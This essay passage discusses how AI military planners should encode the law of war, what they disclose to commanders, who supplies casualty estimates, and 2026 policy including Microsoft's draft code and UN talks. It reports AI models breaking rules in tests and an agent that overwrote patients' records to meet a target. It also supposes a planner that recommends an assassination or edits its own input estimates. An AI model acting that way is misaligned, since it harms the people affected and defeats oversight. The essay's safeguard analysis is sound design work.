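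Another reply is that no sensible person would act on this argument, because most people would take its conclusion as proof that the theory was wrong. D'Alessandro agrees about people but thinks nobody can rely on an AI to have the same common sense. Current models may well have absorbed much of it from human writing. But models in the civilian tests described earlier often broke rules and then judged their own conduct unethical, so the ability to recognise that an act is wrong does not reliably stop a model from doing it.

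*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* puts more trust in rules. It argues that much of the safety people get from shaping an AI's motives will come from a disposition to reject rogue actions as such, rather than from shared long-term goals, and that this disposition need not resemble human morality. This is compatible with much of D'Alessandro's case, which targets moral theories that evaluate almost any act. Sanwoolu (2025), in *Kantian deontology for AI*, argues that AI could be aligned within Immanuel Kant's ethics because the transformer models behind chatbots have a functional equivalent of practical judgement. If that is right, an AI could follow Kant's ethics, but the argument does not address what might go wrong if it did.

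A planner that can only rank plans for a commander has no means of disabling humanity, and D'Alessandro accepts that deontological methods may be useful in more restricted systems. The argument still reveals a mistake that a military engineer could easily make. Suppose a planner's top objective is to minimise the number of violations over the whole war. It predicts that its own side will carry out ten unlawful strikes, and that assassinating the president would end the war before they happen. One violation is fewer than ten, so it recommends the assassination. It would reject the assassination if it instead had to follow a rule that no plan it recommends may contain a forbidden act.

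D'Alessandro argues that adding absolute safety rules to a moral theory also leaves problems unsolved. If a system permits only acts whose chance of being safe is above some threshold, the threshold is arbitrary, and the system has no basis for choosing the less harmful of two acts that both fail. D'Alessandro quotes the philosopher Mitch Barrington's requirements for the right theory, which would forbid acts that are likely enough to violate a duty, let good consequences justify small risks, minimise the severity of violations and put higher duties before lower ones. A planner could approximate this with a limit on q, a penalty for risks below the limit and ranked objectives for cases where no act passes, though each part would require its own arbitrary number.

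### What the commander sees

Designers have to decide whether a planner that rejects assassinating a president should tell anyone that the option scored better. Telling the commander lets someone correct the planner's mistakes, such as labelling the president a civilian when he holds a commission in the army. The commander is also responsible for the plan and may object to software that hides how many more casualties the lawful option is expected to cause. Repeated findings that assassination would save thousands of lives may reveal a fault in the planner's forecasts, or give the government a reason to seek a change in the law openly.

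However, a message that an excluded plan would save 1,250 lives puts pressure on someone who may have seconds to decide. The number looks precise, but a difference that small could easily be an error. On Kutz's account, discussing a forbidden option is also an early stage in the weakening of a taboo. And a full plan with a route, a weapon and a date makes the killing easier to carry out, even with a warning label.

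Whether a planner should disclose the plans it excludes depends largely on who would see them. Suppose lawyers review 100 excluded plans and find that five were lawful after all. Showing the same 100 plans to commanders would correct no further errors, and a commander might approve one of the 95 unlawful plans. This favours giving the commander the lawful options, with a note that the planner excluded others and on what legal grounds, and giving the details to a legal adviser outside the chain of command. If an excluded plan scored better and the commander asks about this, the planner should not deny it, but can refer the question to the adviser.

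The lawyers may also be under pressure. An adviser who knows that the lawful plan will kill 17,500 more people might look harder for a reason to reclassify the president. Withholding each plan's total death toll until after the legal review would reduce that temptation. To judge proportionality, the lawyers would still need to know the expected civilian harm and military advantage of each attack, but not how the plan ranks overall.

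The planner's search method determines what it can disclose. If its designers remove the president from the target list at the start, it never calculates how many lives his death would save. This keeps people from being tempted to break the rule against killing him, but it also prevents them from learning how many more people die because of it. A defence ministry that wants to know could run the full search in exercises with invented countries and publish the average number of additional deaths under the rule across hundreds of simulated wars.

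A planner's wording also matters. In *America's First War in Age of LLMs Exposes Myth of AI Alignment*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that language models make violence feel reasonable to generals and the public by describing it in abstractions. When Salvaggio asked one model to describe, without euphemism, what happens when children are bombed at school, its answer was immediately removed for breaking the usage policy, while other models produced gore. This is an opinion piece, and graphic descriptions might numb officers instead of making them hesitate. But if a planner's safeguards let it write "20 expected casualties" and stop it from saying who they are, the commander lacks information relevant to the decision.

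### Who supplies the numbers and who changes the rules

Staff who want to kill the president can get a plan that does so without changing the constraints on killing, by raising the estimated probability that he is a combatant or lowering the estimated number of bystanders. The people who propose a strike should therefore not be the only ones who estimate its toll. The estimates should be entered before the planner begins its search, in a form it cannot edit. Otherwise the planner could alter them to meet its objective, as a civilian agent did when it overwrote patients' records to meet a recruitment target.

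Forecasts of deaths are more useful as ranges than as single figures, provided somebody checks them against the true toll. If a team gives ranges that it expects to contain the true toll 90% of the time, about 90 of its next 100 should do so. If only 60 do, the planner can widen the team's ranges until the team improves. This requires honest counts of the dead after each strike, which armies have often failed to make. It would also work much better for single strikes than for whole wars, because no team will ever forecast a hundred wars.

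Someone must also be able to change the constraints, because laws change and programmers make mistakes. But a hard constraint that a commander can switch off with one click works like a very small penalty. A sensible arrangement would let any legal adviser tighten a rule immediately, but require joint written approval from a minister and a senior lawyer, and a delay, to loosen one. This would not stop a government determined to loosen the rules, as Israel's did for killings of Iranian officials with a single announcement, but it would record who loosened them.

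Blycha and colleagues argue that an organisation that writes the run-time rules for its own AI agents can control which resources they reach, but that this does not settle what authority they act under. An army that writes, enforces and can rewrite all of its planner's constraints has the same problem. Changes to the constraints could require approval from a parliament, a court or an allied government, though few armies would accept this in wartime.

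### Policies in late 2026

The main American policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, is about human control. Its January 2023 version requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and requires senior officials to review many new autonomous weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. A planner that ranks assassinations for a human to approve does not fit that definition.

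The Pentagon's broader principles for AI, adopted in 2020, cover planners. Anneken and colleagues summarise them as responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. To be governable, a system must let people switch it off if it shows unintended escalatory behaviour. But a planner that minimises deaths may recommend an assassination because it is following its objective, so it is not clear that anyone would call the behaviour unintended. NATO's similar list adds lawfulness. Neither list specifies whether engineers should write the law as a penalty or as a hard constraint.

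Microsoft comes closer in a draft code of conduct for its own models, published on 14 September 2026. Its guiding idea is that "people matter more than AI", as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct* (2026). The draft bars models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning, according to Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, says the document is 37 pages long and is meant to guide development from 2027.

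A planner fails the task by returning an empty list when no lawful plan recovers the province. Putting the rules ahead of the task is right, but it prevents unlawful plans only if the model's rules include the law of war. The draft ranks human control above finishing a task, which does not rule out assassination, because the human in control can order one. On a strict reading of the ban on hidden reasoning, a model would break the code if it considered an assassination attempt, found that it saved more lives and left it out without saying so, but not if it never searched for that option.

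The dispute between Anthropic and the US government is about whether a supplier can set constraints at all. Salvaggio recounts that the company refused to let the government use its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Trump administration threatened to force it to comply under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry. Shortly before the war with Iran, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. The Wall Street Journal reported that within hours military officials were asking Anthropic's model Claude for targeting advice. In early March the company was challenging the designation and still talking to the Pentagon.

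Salvaggio concludes that trusting AI companies to design ethical systems is no longer a solution, because a government can seize what an objecting company has made. This is slightly overstated, since the refusal forced the government to make its demand in public, which a silent change to a planner's settings would not have done. But a company's limits last only as long as the customer cannot override them or buy from someone else. These limits would also not have covered the example, because a model that advises a human commander to kill a president is neither an autonomous weapon nor a tool of mass surveillance.

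International rules are further off. UN talks on weapons that work with little or no human oversight ended on 21 November 2026 with a pledge to develop new rules within two years. Around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). A diplomat from a country that supports new laws called the result "disappointing but could have been much worse". ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) is more negative, describing the effort as stalled. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that governments left open whether the rules will be legally binding.

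Even the binding treaty those countries wanted would be aimed at systems that identify and engage targets on their own. A human still makes the decision if an officer has an hour to study a planner's list and then approves the assassination at the top.
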